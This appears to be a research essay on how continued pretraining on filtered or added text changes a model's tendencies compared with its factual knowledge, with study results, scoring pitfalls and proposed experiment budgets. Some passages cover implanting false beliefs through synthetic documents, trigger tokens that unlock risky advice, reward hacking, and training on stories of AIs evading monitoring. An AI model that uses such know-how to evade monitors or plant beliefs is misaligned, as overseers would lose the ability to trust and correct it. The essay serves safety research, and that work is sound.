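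The difference in size disappears if the comparison uses a single fact. Choosing one tone out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and so does choosing the World Health Organization's founding year from the ten years in the right decade. An exam such as MMLU covers thousands of separate facts, so the average score falls far only if the model loses many of them, whereas one change of tone can affect every reply.

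### Tendencies and knowledge in the same run

An early study, *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024), measured dispositions and factual knowledge in the same continued pretraining run. Li and Lee trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a billion tokens of general text in Traditional Chinese. They also tested the pretrained Llama 2 model that Meta had used to make the chat model.

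| Measure | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2 chat | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, in English | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| ARC, school science questions in English | 53.0 | 53.6 | 52.0 |
| C-Eval, an exam in Chinese | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| TruthfulQA, in English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxic outputs, English prompts | 20.3% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Toxic outputs, Chinese prompts | 24.8% | 0.22% | 5.74% |
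| Average sentiment, English prompts | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Average sentiment, Chinese prompts | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 79% | 1% | 84% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 80% | 10% | 55% |

TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to true answers rather than common misconceptions. The sentiment score comes from a bias test, and a higher score means more positive sentiment.

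Li and Lee concluded that the model's knowledge was mostly unaffected while its reliability declined. That fits their results, but the pretrained model's scores suggest a different explanation. Post-training had given Llama 2 its politeness but hardly any of its knowledge, so the pretrained and chat models scored within a point of each other on every knowledge test. If continued pretraining had returned the chat model fully to its pretrained state, the model would have lost the tendencies it gained in post-training, but its knowledge scores would have barely changed.

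The model did move in that direction, going about four-fifths of the way back on English TruthfulQA, three-quarters on Chinese sentiment, and a bit under a quarter on Chinese toxicity. So the experiment compares recently acquired tendencies with knowledge acquired long before. Facts that a model learned in post-training might have been just as fragile.

The rise in toxicity was also confined to Chinese. Before the extra training, the chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English. Li and Lee also trained several versions of the model through small adapters, and the versions that answered more of the Chinese prompts in Chinese were more toxic on those prompts. A version that answered 1% of them in Chinese produced toxic text 0.17% of the time, compared with 0.79% for one that answered 29% in Chinese and 7.97% for one that answered 91% in Chinese. The model may have started writing in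 a language in which post-training had taught it little politeness, rather than losing the politeness it had learned.

#### A later study with a control

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes a control continuation, which Li and Lee's study lacked. Xing and Hong's team continued training four assistant models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts. In one comparison, the "junk" posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. The team then gave every model the same brief instruction tuning. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores out of 100.

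| Measure | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, direct answer | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| ARC Challenge, reasoning first | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining details in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism questionnaire | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
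| Agreeableness questionnaire | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

The junk posts changed some abilities at least as much as they changed the average trait. Across the eight traits the team measured, the junk and control models differed by an average of 12 points, compared with 15 points for science questions answered with reasoning and 19 for long texts. The contrast is striking only when psychopathy is compared with science questions answered directly. Even the control posts raised psychopathy by more than 37 points while lowering scores on those questions by about one point, but psychopathy was the most changeable of the eight traits.

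Those abilities are skills rather than stored facts, and the score for direct science answers, the closest thing here to a test of facts, fell less. The psychopathy score was also erratic, at 40, 39, 29, 74 and 76 when junk made up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the posts. The corpus was tiny for continued pretraining, and the instruction tuning accounts for an unknown part of the difference from the original model.

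### How scoring can create a gap

Most of this research uses different kinds of scores for dispositions and factual knowledge. Li and Lee scored toxicity on text the model wrote, but on the exams they only checked which option had the highest probability. The paired toxicity and MMLU scores for UniDetox have the same problem.

The scoring method can affect whether a fact appears to be lost. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%, and further training reverses the two figures. A score based on repeated sampling falls from 60% to 40%, so the right answer is still common. A score based on the most probable answer changes from right to wrong, as if the model had lost the fact.

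The drop from 60% to 40% multiplies the odds of the right answer by 4/9. The table shows the effect of the same factor on an insult that starts at a probability of 6% and on a fact that the model knows better.

| Output | Probability of the output | Single most likely reply | Output appears at least once in 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 6% → 2.8% | Polite → polite | 79% → 50% |
| Well-known fact | 95% → 89% | Right → right | 100% → 100% |
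| Uncertain fact | 60% → 40% | Right → wrong | 100% → 100% |

The training had the same effect on all three outputs, but a researcher who counted insults and checked the model's top answer about the well-known fact would report that toxicity had halved while knowledge had survived. If the researcher instead tested the uncertain fact and checked only the most likely reply for insults, they would report that knowledge had been lost while toxicity was unchanged.

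Researchers could score facts in the same way as toxicity. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose such a measure for models that have gone through unlearning:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k sampled answers to a question, and E is the expected value. If each answer is either right, with probability q, or wrong, this equals 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With k = 25, that is the formula for toxicity probability.

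In most of the tests, facts that unlearning seemed to have removed, judging by the model's best answer, reappeared as more samples were drawn. One test question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Models treated with three unlearning methods gave irrelevant text as their best answer, but each produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples.

However, a model retrained without the news story also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. With enough samples, a model can guess an answer it never learned, so this score also needs a comparison with a model that never trained on the relevant text.

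### When the new text contradicts a fact

Clean text gives a model examples that go against a rude tendency, but it usually doesn't cover the facts tested in an exam. Tice and colleagues' experiments had the same imbalance, because the team added documents that directly addressed an AI's choices but not the material in general benchmarks. Average scores on those benchmarks fell by only 2 to 4 points.

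If contradiction is what matters, training on text that contradicts a fact should change what the model says about that fact and leave unrelated tendencies alone. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came close to testing this in *Layer of Truth*. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest-running animal. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that stated either version, in the style of news stories, forum posts or academic papers.

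They measured the model's preference on each question x as

ΔLL = log p(true answer | x) − log p(false answer | x)

A negative result means the model now favors the falsehood. When 10% of the statements were false, models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. That share rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were. The share of answers that matched neither version changed little, so the models were replacing true answers with false ones instead of becoming uncertain. Meanwhile, scores on TruthfulQA and a harmlessness test did not change significantly in six of eight conditions.

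In these experiments, knowledge changed more readily than dispositions. But the training was extreme, because the corpus contained only statements of the chosen facts. Besides changing 52 answers, it sharply lowered scores on a common-sense test, and after long training the models' explanations broke down into repetition. A control run on true statements did much less damage, so the falsehoods caused most of the harm.

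#### How deeply the new answer goes

More varied documents can change a fact without such obvious damage. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write news articles, textbook passages and papers from an imaginary world in which some false claim was true. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 assistant on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set, for example, described bakers baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

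The models usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That would be at most 0.5% of a billion-token continuation. The false answer also affected other tasks. A model trained on the cake documents could use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the higher temperature could influence its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

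For most of the claims, the models maintained the falsehood when told that they had been fine-tuned on something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns. The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. For most claims, the probes labeled the falsehood true and the original fact false.

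Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Stricter probes could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from ordinary knowledge.

A model can also retain the old fact while giving the new answer. In its reasoning about cakes, a smaller Qwen model wrote that 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F. It still had the correct temperature, just as models often keep tendencies that later training has suppressed. Slocum and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their results show that documents can override a fact but don't establish that they remove it.

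*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models trained this way may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. That model tended to drop the claim when told to examine its own reasoning, while the trained models mostly kept it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that beliefs trained in through documents held up better under push-back than beliefs supplied in the prompt. Both studies implanted claims of fact, so neither shows whether documents can change a model's values as deeply.

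#### A denial is not enough

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (*Negation Neglect*, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe the claim. This fits the gradient argument, since training on a document that repeats a claim after the words "the following is false" still trains the model to predict the words of the claim.

The form of a denial affects what models learn from it. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect* on the forum LessWrong, one participant stressed that models learn something very different from "X is not Y" than from a warning followed by "X is Y". Another LessWrong user, gabeorosan, found in informal experiments that models mostly ignored a flat denial but believed the claim less if the document attributed it to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject it. Slocum and colleagues instead used documents that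 gave a rival answer and described a world in which it made sense.

Even training a model on an updated fact doesn't always make it reject the old one. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) continued training two models on updated facts and then asked them whether the old statements were true. Both still said "True" more than 97% of the time. However, a model that tends to say "True" to everything would give the same result, and an outdated statement can still be true of the past. Asking the model to choose between the old and new facts would be a better test.

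Some training covers a subject without contradicting what the model already knows about it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the catalog codes of 400 biological terms and followed 43 codes that it already knew, about half of them in the training data. The model got 24 of the 43 wrong at least once during training. At any given point, it was about a tenth as likely to lose a code in the training data as one outside it. The training never contradicted the codes it left out, but it taught the model to answer the same kind of question with hundreds of other codes.

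#### Where the dividing line falls

Results from the different kinds of study are easier to compare side by side.

| | New text contradicts it | New text is silent about it |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency | GPT-2's toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% | In Tice and colleagues' models, misaligned choices stayed near their starting rate during unrelated training |
| A fact | In Churina and colleagues' models, false answers rose above 55% | In Li and Lee's model, exam scores changed by less than three points |

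The differences are clearer between the columns than between the rows. These results come from different models and use different scores, so they can't show that contradiction fully explains the differences. A tendency can also weaken when the training text doesn't address it, as when Minder and colleagues' models lost some good behavior during chemistry training.

In practice, the contrast still holds for tone, which almost any clean text contradicts. But we shouldn't expect it to hold for tendencies that ordinary text rarely bears on, or for facts that the new text contradicts.

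### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would train one narrow tendency and one narrow fact into the same model, with equal exposure to each. For example, researchers could write 200 documents in which people who mention a late tram always insult the driver, and 200 of similar length saying that an invented observatory opened in 1931. They would spread both sets evenly through the training data and continue training until the model produced the insult and the year equally often, say 80% of the time. They should repeat this with perhaps 50 such pairs, because any one pair might be unusual.

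The researchers would then continue training copies of the model on three kinds of text. One would leave out all mention of trams and the observatory. Another would mention both, but with a courteous remark about the driver and a different opening year. The control would keep the original documents. They would score the insult and the year in the same three ways:

- **Probability:** Compare the probability of the original words with that of a fixed alternative, using the log-likelihood difference that Churina and colleagues used for facts.
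- **Elicitation:** Draw the same number of samples for each, with and without an equally helpful hint, and compare the results with a model that never trained on the documents.
- **Relearning:** Count how many examples bring each one back to 80%, and how many the untrained model needs to reach the same level.

Sampling and relearning should partly agree. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked their model for the codes of 800 human disease features, 50 times each, before fine-tuning a copy of it on those codes. The codes that appeared in at least one sample took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn, compared with 11.4 for the rest. The difference held after they adjusted for how often the terms and codes appeared in medical literature. So if a fact is missing from a model's best answer but turns up in samples, the weights probably still contain something that makes it easier to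 relearn.

Narrow tendencies would also suit relearning tests better than general rudeness. With 50 unrelated tendencies, researchers could retrain the model on half and test the other half, as Deeb and Roger did with facts. They would still have to check that teaching the untrained model some of the tendencies doesn't produce the others.

If tendencies are easier to change than facts, the insult should fade faster than the year with both filtered texts. If the speed depends on whether the text contradicts them, the insult and the year should both fade quickly when the text supplies a different ending and slowly when it leaves the subject out.

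One objection is that an insult tied to late trams is hardly a disposition, since a disposition appears across many contexts. The researchers could answer this by spreading the insults over 50 subjects and choosing a fact that affects 50 kinds of task, as the baking temperature affected recipes, oven software and maintenance budgets. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents barely changed a model's direct answers but made it apply the new fact much more widely. If a broad tendency still faded faster than an equally broad fact when both were contradicted equally and scored the same way, that would be good evidence that dispositions and facts differ in kind.

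## What can continued training show about filtering for values and filtering for capabilities?

A developer choosing a filter for the next model needs to know the effect of never training on certain documents, but continued training on filtered text shows only the effect of dropping them late. For capabilities, the two effects can differ so much that a capability surviving continued training is almost no evidence against the filter. For values, continued training can exaggerate or miss the effect of a change in the data. The problem disappears only for a developer who plans to intervene late anyway, because continued training then tests the planned intervention directly.

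| Result, compared with the control continuation | Reasonable inference about making the same change from the start |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge stays the same | None |
| Hazardous knowledge falls | The filter removes relevant text, but the model may still hold the knowledge |
| Knowledge of neighboring subjects falls | The filter would probably do at least as much damage |
| Filtering leaves an unwanted tendency unchanged | None |
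| Filtering weakens an unwanted tendency | The remaining text probably counts against the tendency, but the size of the effect is a guess |
| Added documents change a tendency | Such documents can teach it late, but early ones may have a different effect |

### Why a capability filter can look useless

In the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues, a model trained from scratch on filtered data scored at chance on the cloze test, while the unfiltered model scored 36%. Suppose a researcher who can't afford to train from scratch takes the unfiltered model, trains it on another billion tokens that have passed through the same filter, and finds the score unchanged. This wouldn't show that the filter doesn't work, because a filter that removed nothing would have given the same result. The model had already learned the facts, and the extra training would do little to remove them.

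A falling score wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone either. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" trained on the English alone. The researchers trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new, randomly initialized model that had copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the advantage must have come from the bilingual model's old weights. Leaving text out is a far less direct treatment than copying an oracle, so a model given continued training on filtered text could reach the same score as one trained on it from scratch and still be very different from it.

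As a compromise, the same researchers damage the suppressed model's weights with random noise, then train the model to reproduce its outputs from before the damage. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute, which is still far more than continued training requires.

Relearning tests can also mislead if they run for too long. Maiwald and colleagues compared how well their largest protein models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After the filtered model trained on the withheld proteins, its correlation was 0.025 higher than the unfiltered model's, a difference well within chance. A researcher who tested the models only at the end of retraining could not tell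 that one of them had ever lacked the knowledge, so it is more useful to measure how quickly each model improves during retraining.

#### Questions a continuation can still answer

A researcher can avoid the false negative by starting from a model that lacks the knowledge, so that the experiment tests what a filter lets through rather than what a model forgets. EleutherAI has released checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered text. A researcher could train one copy of a checkpoint further on strictly filtered text and another on more loosely filtered text, then measure how much hazardous knowledge each copy gains. The differences may be small, though. In the biology study, loosening the filter for the last 50 billion tokens left the cloze score only about two points higher, so distinguishing two good filters would require more questions than the thousand or so in that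 test.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use papers published after the model's training data ended. The model has never read them, so continuing its training with and without them is a fair test of whether a filter keeps their new findings out.

Continued training can also reveal damage to neighboring subjects. The keyword list in the biology study has 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and Taq DNA polymerase, a common laboratory enzyme. On a test set of scientific papers and flagged web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. To check for side effects, O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately from the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with biology. With the same split in a continued training run, a drop in school biology relative to the control would be a warning, since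 a model that had never read the removed text would presumably know even less. The absence of a drop doesn't rule out damage, because the model may be remembering what it learned before.

### How a value filter can look better or worse than it is

Text tends to affect a model more when it comes late in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, added faint noise to some training examples and later tested whether they could detect it in the model's gradients. They detected noise added late in training more reliably than noise added early. In their late continuations, Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate back to three-quarters of its pretraining peak and then lowered it to zero while training on the new documents. No later pretraining could therefore dilute the effect of those documents, as it can when documents are spread through the whole of training.

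Post-training can then shrink the effect. Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit where several of Tice's team work, argues in its 2026 agenda that long reinforcement learning may be the most important source of misalignment, and that replications of alignment pretraining have already shown such degradation. A researcher who tests only the base model after a late addition will therefore tend to overestimate the effect that users of the finished assistant would notice.

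Continued pretraining that only filters the data is more likely to understate the effect of filtering than to overstate it. Tice and colleagues clearly reduced misaligned choices by filtering data when pretraining from scratch, but continuing to pretrain an existing model on a billion tokens with the same filter might show no effect.

A model that has stopped being cruel can still recognize cruelty, but one that was never trained on text about it may not be able to. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, and with ordinary text generation, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. The others were also trained on refusals and on harmful text rewritten to explain the harm. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they gave their base models a personality test. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one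 on traits such as psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to random.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at limiting a model's capabilities than at shaping its values. Explaining a laboratory method takes precise knowledge that only a small share of documents supply, so a filter can keep it out. A model can be toxic or attempt a harmful request without such knowledge, and it may need some familiarity with bad behavior to resist it. In support, they tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

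If they are right, continued training can make a value filter look safer than it is, because the continued model loses some of the habit but keeps the understanding. But the toxicity experiments described earlier suggest the opposite, since training from scratch on strictly filtered text reduced toxic output more than continued training did. The answer may depend on the test, because not knowing about toxic content could help a model when it only has to finish a sentence but hurt when it has to recognize a harmful request.

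### One experiment on a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has Tice and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model and 1,200 H100 hours, about 6% of the compute for a from-scratch run. The researcher wants to test whether removing text about AI reduces misaligned choices, and whether removing papers on biological threats weakens the model's knowledge of those threats. The same runs can test both because the two kinds of document hardly overlap. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly combined ten experiments in one pretraining run, altering 1.8% of the data. They used short continuations to check whether the experiments interfered with each other and found very little interference, although two broad tendencies might interfere more than their mostly narrow experiments did.

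The design has three arms, each with a billion tokens per run:

- **Control continuation:** a random sample of the model's own training data.
- **Filter-only continuation:** the same sample in the same order, with flagged documents replaced by ones that passed the filter.
- **Added-document continuation:** the control sample, with 50 million tokens replaced by new documents in which an AI faces a hard choice and makes a good one.

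Three random seeds and two learning rates for each arm make 18 runs.

| Item | Calculation | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 18 runs × 36 hours | 648 |
| Identical post-training on 0.5 billion tokens | 18 models × 18 hours | 324 |
| Relearning tests on 200 million tokens | 20 models × 7.2 hours | 144 |
| Generating and scoring answers | | 84 |
| Total | | 1,200 |

The two extra models in the relearning tests are trained from scratch on filtered data, one for each subject. Post-training is the step most likely to exceed the compute budget. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, which would take 144 hours per model and 2,592 hours for all 18. Shorter post-training fits the compute budget, but it may remove less of the effect than a developer's full post-training would.

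#### Replay and learning rates

All three arms replay old data, because their ordinary text comes from the model's own training set. The filter has to cover the replayed text too, or replay will put the removed documents back. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining for the biology study and now works at Geodesic, has expressed surprise online at how often safety researchers leave replay out. O'Brien wrote that they then often struggle with incoherent models that have forgotten a lot, although the remedy is well known among capabilities researchers. Exact replay is difficult when a developer hasn't published its data, which is a good reason to use a fully open model.

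O'Brien has also questioned whether training an already post-trained assistant on plain documents gives realistic results. In this design, the model trains on the documents before post-training, as it would in a developer's own pipeline.

The two runs could use constant learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.00005. By the scaling argument given earlier, the slower run needs four times as many steps to push a tendency equally far, but builds up only half as much random drift. The faster run after 250 million tokens should therefore be compared with the slower run after a billion. If drift causes the loss of facts, the faster run should have lost more of them.

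#### Testing beyond the default output

The researcher would first ask each model the questions without cues, then repeat them with cues that recall the removed text, such as telling the model that it is the computer in a science-fiction film. The control models need the same cues, because a cue can change any model's answers.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, showed how much such cues can matter. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, which they marked with an invented token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice in that mode. Without the token, it gave risky advice on 21% of questions. Telling it that it was in "quarantine mode", still without the token, raised this to 51%. The same cue had produced no risky advice before the fine-tuning, so the cue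 alone didn't cause the behavior.

For the relearning tests, the researcher would briefly retrain each model on misaligned examples and, separately, on part of the biology material, then test it on the rest. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used several learning rates and judged each model by its fastest recovery. This is sensible because one badly chosen rate can make any model look resistant.

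#### What subtracting the control changes

The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. They stand for averages over three seeds at the lower learning rate, after the same post-training.

| Measure | Starting model | Control | Filter-only | Added documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices | 35% | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze test | 36% | 34% | 33% | 34% |
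| School biology | 50% | 49% | 44% | 49% |

Misaligned choices fell by eight points and hazardous knowledge by three after training on filtered text. In the control, which had no filter, they fell by six and two points, so the filter accounts for two points of the drop in misaligned choices and one point of the drop in hazardous knowledge. Without the control, the researcher would attribute the full drops to filtering, which would look like good support for the idea that dispositions change more readily than facts.

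Even those may be chance. If runs within an arm typically differ by s points (their standard deviation) and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference is

SE = s · √(2/n)

With s = 2 and n = 3, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a difference must reach about 4.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the drop in school biology and the effect of the added documents are that large. Detecting a two-point effect would take ten or more runs per arm. Comparing filtered and control runs that share a sample could reduce the noise, but only if much of it comes from the sample.

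A standard deviation of two points is a guess. When O'Brien, Young and colleagues repeated their main midtraining run with newly drawn documents, the rate of risky advice was 26% instead of 21%.

The added-document arm also needs its own control. In the same study, documents about misbehaving AIs reduced misalignment on broader tests by an average of 20 points. Three sets of documents without unsafe behavior, including one about an AI that steers every conversation towards baking, reduced it by 13 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than the lesson the documents were meant to teach. A fourth arm with neutral stories about AI would add about 370 hours to the budget, but it would be more useful than the second learning rate to anyone mainly interested in values.

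### Checking the cheap method against the expensive one

Released model suites such as Tice and colleagues' make it possible to find out how far a continuation can stand in for a from-scratch run. One simple measure of agreement is

r = (change after the late intervention) ÷ (change after the same intervention throughout training)

A value of 1 means that the cheap method gives the same answer as the expensive one. These are the changes in misaligned choices on the textbook questions after post-training, relative to the unfiltered model's 29.2%:

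| Added documents | Throughout training | Late continuation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| About aligned AI | −19.6 points | −16.6 points | 0.85 |
| About misaligned AI | −10.2 points | +9.8 points | −0.96 |

The late continuation predicted the effect well for aligned documents, but for misaligned documents it got the size about right and the direction wrong. Someone who had validated the method only on aligned documents would have been badly misled about misaligned ones. These values are rough because each rests on single runs without a control continuation.

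Validation therefore has to cover several interventions of the kind the researcher wants to study. It would be convincing if r were positive and reasonably steady across them after identical post-training, and if the researcher used r to predict the outcome of a from-scratch run before seeing it. Agreement in default output would justify conclusions only about default output. Conclusions about removal would also require the late and from-scratch models to relearn at similar rates, which the experiment with the Korean oracle makes unlikely for capabilities.

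Even this check is difficult for continuations that only filter the data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering from the start of pretraining lowered misaligned choices on the same questions from 29.2% to 24.6%, measured after post-training. Three runs per arm could barely detect a 4.6-point difference, and filtering only late in training would probably have a smaller effect.

More comparisons would help, and they would not each require a full training run. With Bordt and Pawelczyk's method, researchers could place ten interventions in one from-scratch run and test each again in its own continuation. Their software runs continuation experiments on OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, whose training data is public.

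Agreement at one model size may not carry over to another. O'Brien, Young and colleagues tuned their method on a 120-billion-parameter model. With the same settings, the method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Training on more documents did not reliably help, and 1.8 billion tokens worked less well than 300 million.

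Geodesic Research has nevertheless decided to move away from full pretraining runs. It explains in its agenda that midtraining "can do the job" and lets the team work with larger open models. Frontier laboratories have also told it that they can adopt changes to midtraining more easily. The decision makes sense because Geodesic wants developers to add documents late, and midtraining experiments test that recommendation directly, but it isn't evidence that late filtering can replace early filtering.

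### Text that teaches values and know-how together

Much writing on AI safety conveys both attitudes and techniques. For example, an article on how developers read a model's written reasoning to catch deception also explains how a model might avoid getting caught. Tice and colleagues don't think their method generally requires filtering, but they make an exception for detailed discussions of such monitoring, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. O'Brien notes that future models will train on detailed post-mortems of AI incidents unless developers filter them out, and that nobody knows how much these post-mortems would help a misaligned model.

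It is hard to filter out attitudes without also removing other content. Tice and colleagues designed their filter to remove portrayals of AI, but the keywords that triggered it most often were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". One of the removed documents reports on a public meeting about military uses of AI. Another is a podcast transcript that includes an advertisement for a free networking course as well as a guest's claim that humans would be in endless genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species.

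Filtering out text about monitoring AI could produce very different models depending on whether the filtered text is used for continued pretraining or for training from scratch. The model trained from scratch would know little about monitoring and have few expectations about how an AI responds to it. The continued model might have somewhat better attitudes but still know how the monitoring works. A researcher therefore can't use the continued model to test whether ignorance of monitoring makes a model easier to supervise.

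Removing the text also has a drawback that a test of default choices would not detect. A model that was never trained on text about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) may be less likely to try it. But if it discovers reward hacking during reinforcement learning, it has less basis for recognizing that its developers would object. It would also be less useful to people studying the problem.

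Rewriting harmful text may preserve more knowledge than removing it. In Sam and colleagues' study, the model trained on rewritten harmful text from the beginning answered 12.7% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. The models were small and the two training sets differed in other ways, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. Another option is to filter individual tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that Rathi and Radford's version of this preserves more of the wanted abilities than removing whole documents does, and that developers could still align the filtered models afterwards. Token-level filtering should work better on a passage of technical detail than on an attitude, which can run through every sentence of a story.

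Adding documents allows a cleaner experiment. A researcher could invent a monitoring technique and write four sets of documents about it. An AI would cooperate with the monitoring in two sets and evade it in the other two. Within each pair, one set would explain how the technique works and the other would only name it. Training on each set with three seeds would require 12 runs of one billion tokens each, taking 432 H100 hours in total. Comparing the cooperation sets with the evasion sets would show how the behavior described in the documents affects the model's choices, and comparing the sets with and without explanations would show whether knowing how the technique works affects them too. The most important question is how the two factors combine, because an explanation might do no harm in a story about cooperation but a lot in a story about evasion.

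No model could know the invented technique beforehand, which avoids the false negative. The researcher could then train all the models further on text that never mentions the technique and measure which fades first, the attitude toward it or the knowledge of how to use it.
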